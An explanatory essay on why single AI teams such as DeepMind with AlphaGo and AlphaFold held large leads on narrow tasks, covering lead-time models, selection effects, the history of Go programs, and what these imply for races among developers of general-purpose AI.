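# Why single AI teams have held large leads on narrow tasks, and what that implies for general-purpose AI

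## What a single-team lead is, and why its cause matters

Several times in artificial intelligence, one research team has been far better at a task than everyone else. The two best-known cases are from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. Its program AlphaGo outplayed all the strongest Go programs from 2015, and its program AlphaFold outscored about a hundred other groups at predicting the shapes of proteins, first in 2018 and by much more in 2020. In general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, different makers have mostly stayed close to one another. Google DeepMind is one of those makers, and it has shared the lead with others despite its large leads in Go and protein prediction.

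A single-team lead is a period in which one team's system is clearly better at a task than every other team's. People have attributed these leads to the problems that laboratories chose, the lack of money in those problems, and the quality of the leading team. Knowing which explanation is right would help us judge whether one developer of general-purpose AI could someday get far ahead of all the others.

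### The main cases

All these systems use machine learning. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program, often many millions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score, rather than writing rules for a good move or a correct shape. Games also allow self-play, in which the program plays against itself, adjusts its numbers to make the winning side's moves more likely, and repeats the process as a slightly stronger player. IBM researchers taught a program backgammon this way in 1992. The purest form of self-play needs only the rules of the game and a great deal of computing, with no record of human play.

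A general-purpose model learns from a broad range of text, images and computer code, and the same model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. AlphaGo and the other systems described here each performed one task.

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in May 2017. Later that year, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a successor that learned by self-play alone and, after three days of training, beat the version Lee had faced by 100 games to 0.

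A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the units. Every two years, the organisers of a blind test called CASP give teams about a hundred chains whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2018 AlphaFold produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of 43 harder targets, against 14 for the next best method. In 2020 its median score was 92.4 out of 100, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020).

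On 13 April 2019, OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 by two games to none with a system called OpenAI Five. The match used a version of the game with 17 heroes to choose from instead of 117, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In October, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) described a system that ranked above 99.8% of active human players of the war game StarCraft II. Both results compare a program with people rather than with another AI team's program, so they don't show how far ahead each team was or whether another laboratory could have done the same that year.

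### Margin, lead time and the cost of catching up

The margin is the size of a lead on the task's own measure. For Go programs that measure is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. A player who is *d* points stronger than the opponent should win a share of games equal to

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a gap of 230 points corresponds to winning 79% of the time. Silver and Hassabis put Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, at about 1,900 points and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at about 3,100. By the formula, a gap of 1,200 points means roughly one loss in a thousand games. Actual play came out much the same. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, ran a tournament in which a weaker, single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against five other programs. It still won 77% of its games against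 Crazy Stone after giving Crazy Stone four free moves at the start.

CASP scores predictions with GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of a protein's units that the prediction puts within a set distance of the right place. Above about 90, the remaining differences may come from errors in the laboratory experiment rather than the prediction. AlphaFold's lead varied a good deal with the difficulty of the proteins. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, said in MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* that on the hardest proteins the lead over the next team had grown from about 6 points in 2018 to 25 in 2020. On moderately difficult ones, the 2020 gap was nearer 15, with AlphaFold at around 90 and the best of the rest typically at 75, according to CASP co-founder John Moult in Scientific American's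 *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. People in the field found even a 15-point lead extraordinary. Entries were anonymous, and *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said group 427, which was AlphaFold, had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

Lead time is a separate measure, the time from one team's result until a second team matches it. A big margin does not necessarily mean a long lead time, as an invented example shows. Suppose several teams build programs to transcribe handwritten ships' logs, scored from 0 to 100 on the letters they get right. The best programs score 60 when one team jumps to 90 by finding a better way to cut the page into lines. A team member describes the method in a talk, and six weeks later a rival with one programmer and a rented machine also scores 90. The margin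 was 30 points, but the lead time was six weeks. Now suppose the best programs already score 90, and one team reaches 93 because it has spent ten years paying clerks to transcribe logs from an archive that lets nobody else in. The margin is only 3 points, but a rival may need most of a decade to close it.

A single team's lead can also last longer than rivals need to match any one of its results, because the team can keep improving its system. After 2018 other groups adapted their systems to work more like AlphaFold. David Baker's group at the University of Washington took up some of DeepMind's ideas and came second in 2020, but Baker called it a "very distant second". DeepMind had hit a limit with its 2018 design and replaced it, so the margin widened while rivals were catching up with the older system. AlphaFold's lead had ended by the 2024 round. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction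 Assessment* ranked the Yang lab first and DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 server second when it judged each team by the prediction the team trusted most, though the difference was not statistically significant.

How long a lead lasts depends partly on the people, computing and money that a second team needs to match the result. Computing is the easiest of these for outsiders to measure, and it varies enormously. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five over ten months, using up to 1,536 graphics processors (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning) just to update the network. AlphaFold's 2020 system took the equivalent of 100 to 200 such processors for a few weeks, which DeepMind described as relatively modest. A university could have found that much computing, but it could not easily have matched the four years that biologists, physicists and computer scientists spent deciding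 what to train. Publication greatly reduces that work because a second team can skip the dead ends, and DeepMind had published its 2018 methods along with code.

The remaining term, active rivals, means teams with the skill and funding to win that are working on the same task at the same time. A contest can have many entrants but few active rivals. About 100 teams from more than 20 countries took part in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, in 2020, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020). But small academic groups had long dominated the field, and few of them could have hired a team like DeepMind's. Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent also entered that year and had the money to compete, but the list of participants doesn't show how many people either company put on the problem.

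### Three explanations

One explanation is that laboratories chose problems with little competition. A laboratory can choose from many open tasks, and if it picks one that no other strong team is working on, it will be far ahead as soon as it succeeds, even if several other teams could have done as well. If this explanation is right, once rivals start working on the same task, they should match the result fairly quickly, at about the leader's cost or less, and first place should then change hands from one round to the next.

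A team may also lack rivals because its result has little commercial value. Companies care about appropriable value, the part of a result's value that the team producing it can turn into income, and this can be close to zero even when the result is important. A program that wins at Go, for example, has few buyers. If this is why the field was empty, rivals will stay away until somebody finds a way to charge for the result. They should then arrive and close the lead, but perhaps more slowly than if the problem had merely been neglected. A leader with something to sell has a reason to stop publishing, and secrecy makes the result more expensive to replicate just when rivals become willing to spend the money.

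The third possible cause is a capability advantage, meaning better people, ideas, organisation, data or computing that would help a team win even against many rivals. If this is the cause, the arrival of strong competitors should make much less difference. The margin might narrow, but the same team should keep winning, including at new tasks. The advantage is still temporary, and how long it lasts depends on what it consists of. Researchers change employers, ideas leak out, and a rival with enough money can buy more computing.

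These explanations can all be true of the same lead. DeepMind may have had better people and more computing power than anyone else in protein prediction, and also worked on a problem where no equally well-funded lab was competing and no product was expected soon. If so, it makes more sense to ask how large the lead would have been, and how long it would have lasted, with ten well-funded rivals or a large market for the result, than to ask which cause was the real one.

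The causes also affect one another. Strong teams may stay away from a problem because it offers little income, but also because it seems too hard. Before AlphaGo, many people thought a program that could beat a professional at Go was at least a decade away, and that kind of reputation deters rivals however much a solution would sell for. A team confident enough in its abilities to ignore the reputation will then have no rivals, and an observer who notices only the lack of rivals will underrate the team.

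### Decisive leads

The question matters beyond the history of technology because people have drawn larger conclusions from these cases. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that one AI project gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it from shaping the future as it likes. He called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". For comparing developers, the less extreme notion of a decisive lead is more useful. It means a lead large enough for one AI project to outmatch all others combined.

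Bostrom argues that a modest lead in AI could become decisive if progress speeds up enough at the right moment. If AI systems take decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a project that is six months ahead will have many competitors at a similar level along the way. If they take a few weeks, a six-month lead is enough for the leader to finish before the runner-up has begun.

A large lead would have some advantages. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes a hypothetical developer that needs six extra months to build and test the means of controlling a very capable system. If a rival is close behind, a developer that takes those months may lose the lead to someone less careful, whereas a developer far in front can take them and stay ahead. A large lead also makes it easier to adopt a safety measure that slows the system down. But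 a tighter race makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. The likely size of leads therefore matters both to people who fear a reckless race and to people who fear a concentration of power.

Some people have continued to expect a decisive lead since the period of the game-playing programs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will have a decisive military advantage, and compared this to the arrival of atomic weapons. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took DeepMind's success at Go as evidence that a single laboratory can pull far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this.

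Whether these cases are good evidence about general-purpose AI depends on what caused the leads. General-purpose AI has several very well-funded developers and brings in large revenues, so a lead that arose because a field was empty, or because nobody could sell the result, is poor evidence about it. A lead based on a capability advantage might carry over, depending on the source of that advantage. Bostrom thought a single company was more likely to make a critical breakthrough in algorithms than to get a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power, since computing is fairly widely spread and money can buy it. If he is right, a lead that DeepMind got from an idea is a closer precedent for a decisive lead than one it got from Google's chips, at least while the idea stays secret.

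## Which problems laboratories choose, and which results are remembered

A laboratory that attempts only problems on which it expects to beat the field will often succeed. An observer who remembers only AlphaGo and AlphaFold will think AI laboratories produce such results regularly. Both kinds of selection make long single-team leads look more typical than they are, and they can do so whether or not the leading team is unusually good.

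### DeepMind's rule for choosing scientific problems

Pushmeet Kohli runs the Google DeepMind unit responsible for AlphaFold and the company's other scientific systems. In May 2026 he explained to Lubroth, in *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence* (2026), that the unit takes on a problem only if it meets four conditions:

1. Researchers in the field agree that a solution would be transformative.
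2. They also agree that somebody will find a solution eventually.
3. Nearly all of them think this won't happen in the next five to ten years.
4. The unit thinks they are right on the first two points and wrong on the third, and that it can solve the problem in a half or a third of the time they expect.

Any success under this rule will appear to put DeepMind far ahead of the field. If specialists expect a problem to take ten more years and DeepMind solves it in a third of that time, the solution arrives more than six years early. In the mildest case, DeepMind solves a five-year problem in half the time and is still two and a half years ahead of expectations. Its lead over other teams may be shorter, because they may catch up quickly once they know a solution exists.

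AlphaFold fits the pattern. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist working on the same problem, recalled in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that two years earlier he had not expected most predictions to score above 90 at CASP until the late 2020s. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score was around 80, about 12 points too low.

The third condition also reduces the number of competitors. A professor who thinks a problem is ten years from a solution has little reason to commit a grant and several students to solving it outright, and is more likely to try to improve an existing method by a few points. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay by Kohli (2026), describes much the same preference. He looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions would make many other discoveries possible, and selects those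 that scientists broadly agree traditional methods won't solve within a decade.

The fourth condition mixes the choice of problem with a capability advantage. The specialists may have been too pessimistic, and any well-funded team that tried would have succeeded. Or they may have been right about how long they would need themselves, and DeepMind was faster because it had better people or more computing power. Kohli's wording fits both explanations. DeepMind may also be better at recognizing which problems expected to take ten years can be solved in three, which would be a capability advantage even if its engineers were no better than anyone else's. To separate these explanations, we would want to compare DeepMind with a similar team that started on the same problem at the same time and was just as optimistic, but the third condition makes such a team unlikely to exist.

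Outsiders also don't notice when the rule fails, because a project whose timing the unit misjudged either takes as long as everyone expected or quietly ends. An overconfident laboratory would therefore still have a public record full of sudden advances. Kohli was also looking back over eight or nine years of work, so the rule may describe the unit's successes better than how it made decisions at the time.

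### Clear scores and popular games

AlQuraishi tried to infer DeepMind's preferences from the outside. He observed that the company gave the most resources to projects likely to attract publicity, and that it liked problems with a clear objective and a way to measure progress. He also thought that the main difficulty had to lie in the machine learning, and that there had to be plenty of data. Protein structure prediction had all of this, including a public leaderboard every two years. Kohli gives similar reasons why the problem suited AI, but does not mention publicity.

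A clear score helps a single team move quickly because the team can use computing power to make progress. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model proposes computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the search continues from the better ones. A human programmer might try a thousand ideas, and the system can try more. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli says that people can use AlphaEvolve wherever they have an evaluator they trust.

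A clear score also makes a lead easier to see. If one laboratory were far ahead at tutoring children or drafting contracts, people would argue about whether it was ahead. We should therefore expect most famous leads to come from tasks with an accepted score, even if large leads are just as common on tasks without one.

AlQuraishi expected DeepMind to run short of suitable problems. The obvious next one was predicting how several proteins fit together, for which he thought there was about a tenth as much data. Researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like for the questions after that, such as what a protein does. He predicted that DeepMind would split its staff among smaller projects and resemble a very well-funded academic group. Kohli's unit has indeed spread into fusion, weather, mathematics, quantum computing and other fields. But it has also built general tools such as AlphaEvolve,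 which AlQuraishi did not forecast.

OpenAI had somewhat different reasons for choosing Dota 2. According to the technology news site Synced (2018), OpenAI's researchers looked through the games on the streaming site Twitch and the online shop Steam. Dota 2 ran on Linux and had an interface that let outside programs play. Synced also noted that beating humans is a convincing way for AI researchers to earn recognition.

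OpenAI (2018) emphasised the scientific reasons for choosing Dota 2. Players can see only part of the map, and OpenAI's program had to choose about 20,000 actions in a typical game, whereas a game of Go usually ends within 150 moves. The company hoped that a system that could handle these difficulties would be useful outside games. It also mentioned that Dota 2 was one of the most popular competitive video games, with annual prizes of $40 million.

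None of these reasons concerns how many other teams were working on the game. They could still have left OpenAI with little competition, because they applied to more than one game. DeepMind took on StarCraft, which OpenAI named as a comparable milestone. The two companies may not have been trying to avoid each other. A second laboratory working on Dota 2 would have had to share the credit, but it could reach a separate milestone by choosing another game.

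Dota 2 was also closer to being solved than researchers thought. OpenAI reported that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that such long games would require fundamentally new methods, but a scaled-up version of an existing method was enough. OpenAI's team got ahead by trying the problem despite sharing this belief, so its lead is better evidence that the choice of problem matters than that the team had superior foresight.

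### Whether promising problems draw rivals

In ordinary science, prestige seems to attract rivals to important problems. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who determine the shapes of proteins by experiment. These biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records who was working on which protein and when.

Hill and Stein started with 128,876 structures that scientists had found with X-rays by 2018. They kept only the first structure of each protein, then excluded some more, which left 20,434. Of these, 4,219 came from government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first, so the main comparison used the other 16,215.

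Hill and Stein measured how promising each project was by predicting how highly the resulting paper would rank in citations over its first three years. They based the prediction only on facts that a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar structure when the first team's became public.

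Projects at the 90th percentile of promise were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than projects at the 10th. About 6% of the less promising projects were in races, so this is an increase of more than 60%.

The economists Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having early results from a new project. Some read that the work would probably appear in a leading journal, and others read that it would probably appear in a middling one. On average, the leading-journal group put the chance that a rival team existed at 72%, and the middling-journal group put it at 57%. When Hill and Stein extended the survey to 8,237 researchers in ten fields, they found an effect in the same direction in every field, with the largest in structural biology.

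So more promising projects do attract more competitors, but races were perhaps surprisingly rare. Even among the most promising structures, only a little over 10% were in one. This figure probably understates competition, because it misses rivals who gave up early and requires the two proteins to be nearly the same. But it is still far below 72%, so either many rivals drop out before they have anything to deposit, or scientists overestimate the competition.

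Hill and Stein point out that their result depends on scientists agreeing about which projects matter. Kohli's first condition requires that agreement, which suggests that many teams should be competing on DeepMind's problems. They aren't, probably because of the third condition. A biologist who starts on a promising protein uses an established method and typically takes less than two years to get from X-ray data to a draft paper, so other biologists can see that the project is feasible. DeepMind looks for problems that most specialists consider important but not yet feasible, and the apparent difficulty keeps away rivals who would otherwise be attracted by the importance.

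Competition also affects how large a step a team publishes. In Hill and Stein's survey, scientists asked to imagine that another team was very probably working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, while those asked to imagine that they were very probably alone said 17. A team without close rivals can wait and announce one large improvement, where a team in a race might publish two smaller ones. Some of the margin at the time of an announcement may therefore come from waiting longer to publish.

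### Public fame and the value of coming second

A task can be famous without being attractive to a second team. Hill and Stein's mathematical model of a race helps to explain why. In the model, scientists compare the credit they expect with the cost of taking part. If we simplify it by assuming that every team finishes and by ignoring delays and differences in quality, a team's expected gain is

$$V\,[\,p\,a + (1-p)\,b\,] - C$$

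where *V* is the value of the result, *p* is the team's chance of finishing first, *a* and *b* are the shares of the value that go to the first and second teams, and *C* is the cost.

Suppose the result is worth 100, the cost is 50, the winner gets the full value and the runner-up gets 40% of it. A team with an even chance of winning expects a gain of 20, so it should enter. If its chance of winning is only 10%, it expects a loss of 4 and should stay out. Now suppose the runner-up gets just 5%. The team with an even chance expects a gain of only 2.5, and the team with a 10% chance expects a loss of 35.5.

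After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Go was probably close to the last case. Millions of people had heard of the match, but the second laboratory to beat a world champion could expect only a fraction of the attention. It was also public knowledge that DeepMind was ahead, so a rival could work out that its chance of being first at anything important was low. Hill and Stein, by contrast, model a secretive field, where scientists cannot see each other's progress and so have no reason to give up.

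AlQuraishi drew a similar conclusion about protein prediction in 2020. He advised researchers who mainly want to improve the world to work on understudied problems, because DeepMind would probably solve whatever it chose to work on. He advised those who stayed in the field to publish between CASP rounds, when DeepMind's announcements would not overshadow their work. He thought people who enjoy a contest might welcome a stronger opponent.

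A visible leader probably discourages some teams and attracts others. There is some evidence that it attracts them, since Microsoft and Tencent both entered the round that followed DeepMind's first win. Which effect is larger will depend on what the other teams hope to gain from the task besides credit.

### The longest of a hundred leads

The second kind of selection, selection on the outcome, means drawing conclusions from cases chosen for their striking results. AlphaGo and AlphaFold come up often in discussions of AI because their leads were large and long, so we can't use them to estimate how large or long a lead usually is.

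An invented example illustrates how strong the effect can be. Suppose that laboratories compete on 100 tasks and that lead times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 months, so the chance that a lead ends in the next month is the same however long it has lasted. Half of the leads will be shorter than about 4 months (6 × ln 2).

To find the longest, imagine that all 100 leads begin on the same day. With 100 of them running, the first takes an average of 6/100 of a month to end. There are then 99 left, so the next takes another 6/99 on average. This continues until a single lead remains, which lasts a further 6 months on average. The expected length of the longest lead is the sum of all these waits:

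$$6\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 31 \text{ months}$$

By the same method, the second longest should last about 25 months and the third about 22. Someone who had heard of only these three would think that a typical lead lasts more than two years, although only about two in a hundred do. The expected length of the longest lead also grows with the number of tasks, reaching about 45 months with 1,000 tasks, even if the competition is otherwise the same.

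All the teams in this example are equally good, so luck alone decides which has the longest lead. Luck is a weaker explanation when one team has several of the longest leads. If ten equal teams share the tasks evenly, the chance that one team holds the two longest leads is one in ten, and the chance that it holds the three longest is one in a hundred. DeepMind led in both Go and protein prediction, which is some evidence that it was better than other teams. But a team that makes more attempts will also tend to hold more of the longest leads. A team that made half of all serious attempts would have a one-in-four chance of holding the top two, even if it were no better than the rest.

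Real lead times may not follow an exponential distribution. If very long leads are more common than that distribution implies, the gap between the typical lead and the most famous one will be even wider. AlphaFold's lead was real, but it would be a mistake to expect the next lead to look like it.

### Records that include the ordinary cases

A better approach is to choose the sample before looking at the results. CASP provides such a sample for one task, because it has ranked the entrants in every round. AlQuraishi wrote that the top groups were often close, and that one method had very rarely dominated the others. Before 2020, the only real exception he could point to was DeepMind's win in 2018. The 2020 round was the fourteenth, so large leads were unusual even in the contest that produced the best-known example.

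For technology in general, the largest collection of sudden jumps in progress comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the group's search for such jumps in 37 measures, including the height of buildings and the power of explosives. The group measured each jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten jumps were clearly worth more than a century of progress, and five more were worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier data were too patchy for the group to be confident.

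The researchers found fifteen clear jumps in 37 measures, but they were looking for jumps and offered bounties for examples, so their collection is also partly selected on the outcome. Some of the measures cover centuries or even millennia. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the base rate of large jumps across all technologies as extremely low.

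The size of a jump depends on how people measure progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none had enough range to cross the Atlantic without stopping. When one did, years of gradual improvement appeared all at once in the record for crossing times. Beating a world champion is a similar threshold, since it doesn't measure the improvements that bring a program close to winning.

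Two of Grace's examples show how much the length of a lead can vary after a large jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Others had little reason to try, because the ship never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first nuclear weapons were a far bigger advance. Earlier explosives were at most about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Yet the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years later, in 1949. These two cases suggest, though they can't prove, that a lead's length depends heavily on how much others want to catch up.

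AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, used one method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. AI Impacts says it may have been a jump in the ability to play several games with the same system, but that it hasn't investigated whether anyone had worked on that ability before. A team can easily make a large jump on a measure that nobody else has tried to improve.

Kohli's unit offers a sample much closer to the cases in question. He told Lubroth that it had taken on roughly two problems a year for eight or nine years, or about 16 to 18 in all. The table lists some of the systems this work produced, with the results Kohli has described in his essay and interviews.

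| System | Task | Reported result | Evidence of a lasting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicting protein shapes | Accuracy close to that of laboratory experiments | First at CASP in 2018 and 2020; another group ranked first in 2024 |
| AlphaMissense | Predicting which small changes to a protein cause disease | Better than other computational methods | Ahead at the time, but for an unknown period |
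| AlphaGenome | Predicting the effects of small changes in DNA | More accurate and more comprehensive predictions | No figures for rival systems |
| GNoME | Finding new materials | 380,000 candidates that should be stable | No comparison with a rival team |
| AlphaEvolve | Finding better algorithms | 48 multiplications instead of 49 for 4-by-4 grids | A new record, but no date for when a rival system matched it |

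Only AlphaFold has a well-documented lead of several years over other teams. If no other system had such a lead, the unit's rate would be about one in 17. The true rate could be higher, because some of the other systems may have stayed ahead for years without a regular contest to show it. It could also be lower, because Kohli chose which projects to talk about, and those he left out are less likely to have produced a striking lead. A lead like AlphaFold's seems to be the exception, even for a unit that picks problems it expects to solve years early.

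## How few rivals lengthen a lead

The example of a hundred leads assumed an average lead time of six months. That average depends on how many other teams are working on the problem. With only one or two rivals, a team can stay ahead for years even if it is no better than they are.

### The wait for a second team

Suppose *N* teams start on a task together. Each finishes at a random time, at a rate of *r* per year, and its chance of finishing in the coming month stays the same however long it has been working. At a rate of 0.2, a team on its own would need 5 years on average. The rates of separate teams add up, so the first of the *N* finishes after an average of 1/(*Nr*) years. The other *N* − 1 teams are still working then, and the expected wait until one of them finishes is

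$$\frac{1}{(N-1)\,r}$$

At a rate of 0.2 per year, the winner's expected lead is 5 years with 2 teams, 1 year with 6 and 3 months with 21. The first few rivals shorten the lead the most. Going from one rival to five cuts it by four years, while adding another fifteen cuts it by only nine more months.

Now suppose one team is faster than the rest and finishes at a rate of *q* per year. The first result arrives after an average of 1/(*q* + (*N* − 1)*r*) years, and the chance that it comes from the fast team is

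$$\frac{q}{q + (N-1)\,r}$$

With five rivals that each have a rate of 0.2 per year, raising the fast team's rate from 0.2 to 2 raises its chance of winning from one in six to two in three and cuts the average wait for the first result from 10 months to 4. But if the fast team wins, its expected lead is still 1 year. That lead depends only on the rivals' rates, because by assumption the rivals are no closer to finishing when the fast team wins than on the day they started.

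A fast team shortens other teams' leads. If one of the five slower teams wins, the fast team is among those trying to catch up, so the expected lead is only about 4 months. In this model, we would therefore recognise a strong team by how often it wins and how quickly it catches up with others, not by the length of its own leads, which depends only on its rivals.

### When work accumulates and teams learn from each other

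The assumption that past work brings a team no closer to finishing is reasonable if everyone is waiting for a lucky idea, but most projects also involve work that accumulates. At the other extreme, suppose a task takes a fixed amount of work that an ordinary team finishes in 5 years. A team that works twice as fast finishes after 2.5 years and leads for another 2.5, whether it has one ordinary rival or twenty. Two ordinary teams that start on the same day finish on the same day, and if one starts two years late, the other leads for two years. The number of rivals then matters only because a larger group is more likely to include a fast team or an early starter.

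Most real projects are probably somewhere between the two. If a task has ten stages, each taking a random time that averages six months, two equal teams will finish about 1.8 years apart on average, instead of 5 years, because good luck in one stage tends to cancel out bad luck in another.

Teams that share methods also tend to finish closer together. If they are all waiting for the same ingredient, such as faster chips, the wait delays them equally and doesn't lengthen anyone's lead. But a shared method can make a field less competitive than it looks. If twenty teams are refining an approach that will never reach the goal, a team with a different approach has no effective rivals until one of the twenty switches.

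Rivals catch up sooner when the winner publishes its work. If the paper makes each rival five times as fast, a single rival needs 1 year instead of 5, and the first of five rivals needs about 10 weeks instead of a year. The paper may also attract teams that weren't trying before.

A lead lasts longer when rivals give up. If four out of five abandon the task when they hear about the result, the expected lead rises from 1 year to 5. If all five do, the lead lasts until somebody new takes an interest, so its length is weak evidence of how hard the result was to match.

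### Who was working on Go

Until 2006, the best Go programs were about as strong as an average amateur, according to *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* by the programmer Pascutto. Progress sped up with Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many continuations of the game, partly at random, and spends more time on the moves that win most often.

Zen, from Japan, and Crazy Stone, from France, then dominated the field. The UEC Cup, an annual tournament for Go programs in Tokyo, had been held nine times by 2016, and Synced (2017) credits Zen with three past wins and Crazy Stone with four. Both programs ran on modest hardware, and *Computer Go* reports that a version of Zen using 26 processor cores reached 5 dan on the online server KGS in 2011. Amateur dan ranks go up to about 7, and professionals have a separate scale above that. Zen beat a professional in 2012 with a head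 start of four stones, and Crazy Stone did the same in 2013.

Two Facebook researchers, Tian and Zhu, did most of the work on a Go program called darkforest, starting in May 2015 (*FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go*, 2017). *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes how they trained a neural network on records of past games to predict players' next moves. Training took about two weeks on four graphics processors in a single machine. When they added tree search, the program reached 5 dan on the KGS Go server, level with Zen and Crazy Stone, and it came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016. So two people needed about eight months to catch up with programs that specialists had been improving for years.

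DeepMind's effort was much larger. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, and Silver and colleagues trained a move-predicting network on 50 graphics processors for three weeks. That is nearly twenty times as many processor-weeks as Tian and Zhu used, but the two networks were about equally accurate, each picking the human player's move about 57% of the time.

The more important addition was a second network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical, so when DeepMind's researchers first trained the network on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. They then had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. Using this network without random playouts, AlphaGo was already stronger than every other program.

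Running AlphaGo on more machines during play mattered less. The version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and it won 77% of its games against a version with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 210 Elo points, roughly a sixth of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone.

The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo all relied on Monte Carlo tree search, so counting the entrants in a tournament would have overstated the competition AlphaGo faced. Facebook did have the money and the right kind of neural network, but it had started work on Go only five months before the Fan Hui match, with two people.

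### The programs that caught up

Tencent started its Go program from almost nothing. On 28 January 2016, shortly after DeepMind published AlphaGo's design, a Tencent vice-president asked the engineer Liu Yongsheng whether he was confident about building one. Liu said he needed to do some research, and spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading about Go. The program, Fine Art, played like an intermediate amateur when he first demonstrated it in March. It beat its first professional in August and a world champion, Jiang Weijie, on 2 November. In March 2017 it won the UEC Cup, which AlphaGo did not enter.

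Liu told Synced that his team had 13 people, that Fine Art's design largely followed the AlphaGo paper, and that it played on less hardware than DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo. He also said Zen and Crazy Stone had both added neural networks over the previous year and become much stronger.

By November 2016, Fine Art was probably at least as good as the AlphaGo of October 2015, which gives that version a lead of about 13 months. But DeepMind had kept improving AlphaGo. Fine Art won one game and lost one against Ke Jie in November 2016, whereas AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in May 2017.

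The AlphaGo paper clearly helped. In the nine years after tree search arrived, no team except DeepMind had built a program that could beat professionals without a head start. With the paper to follow, a new team did it in seven months. Other improvements in machine learning may have helped too, but judging by Liu's account, the team's design almost certainly came from the paper.

*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) gives a different account, in which attempts to copy the first AlphaGo failed because outsiders couldn't easily get enough records of expert games. Fine Art is a counterexample, and the records were not especially scarce. DeepMind trained its move-predicting network on 160,000 games from KGS, and Tian and Zhu used a public collection of about 170,000 games from the same server.

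DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The program learned without human games, but its training took a great deal of computing. The programmers behind *Leela Zero*, a free reimplementation, estimated that repeating the training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years. They asked volunteers to share the work, since 1,700 home computers could in principle finish it in one year.

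Facebook had enough computing power to reproduce AlphaGo Zero alone. Tian and Zitnick (2018) say in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that their group began the work early in 2018. It released the finished program, ELF OpenGo, on 2 May. The program beat top human players 20–0 and was arguably as strong as the smaller of DeepMind's two AlphaGo Zero networks, so DeepMind's lead over Facebook was between six and seven months. Tencent also released PhoenixGo, a program with AlphaGo Zero's design, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that PhoenixGo's trained network is available too. Anyone could then start from a strong program without paying to train one.

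The computing needed to train a strong Go program fell quickly. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which overtook ELF OpenGo using about a fiftieth of the computing. Wu, the sole author, worked at the trading firm Jane Street. One of his improvements was to make better use of each practice game. AlphaGo Zero learned only who had won, whereas KataGo also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end, so if it lost because it had misjudged one corner, it could learn which one.

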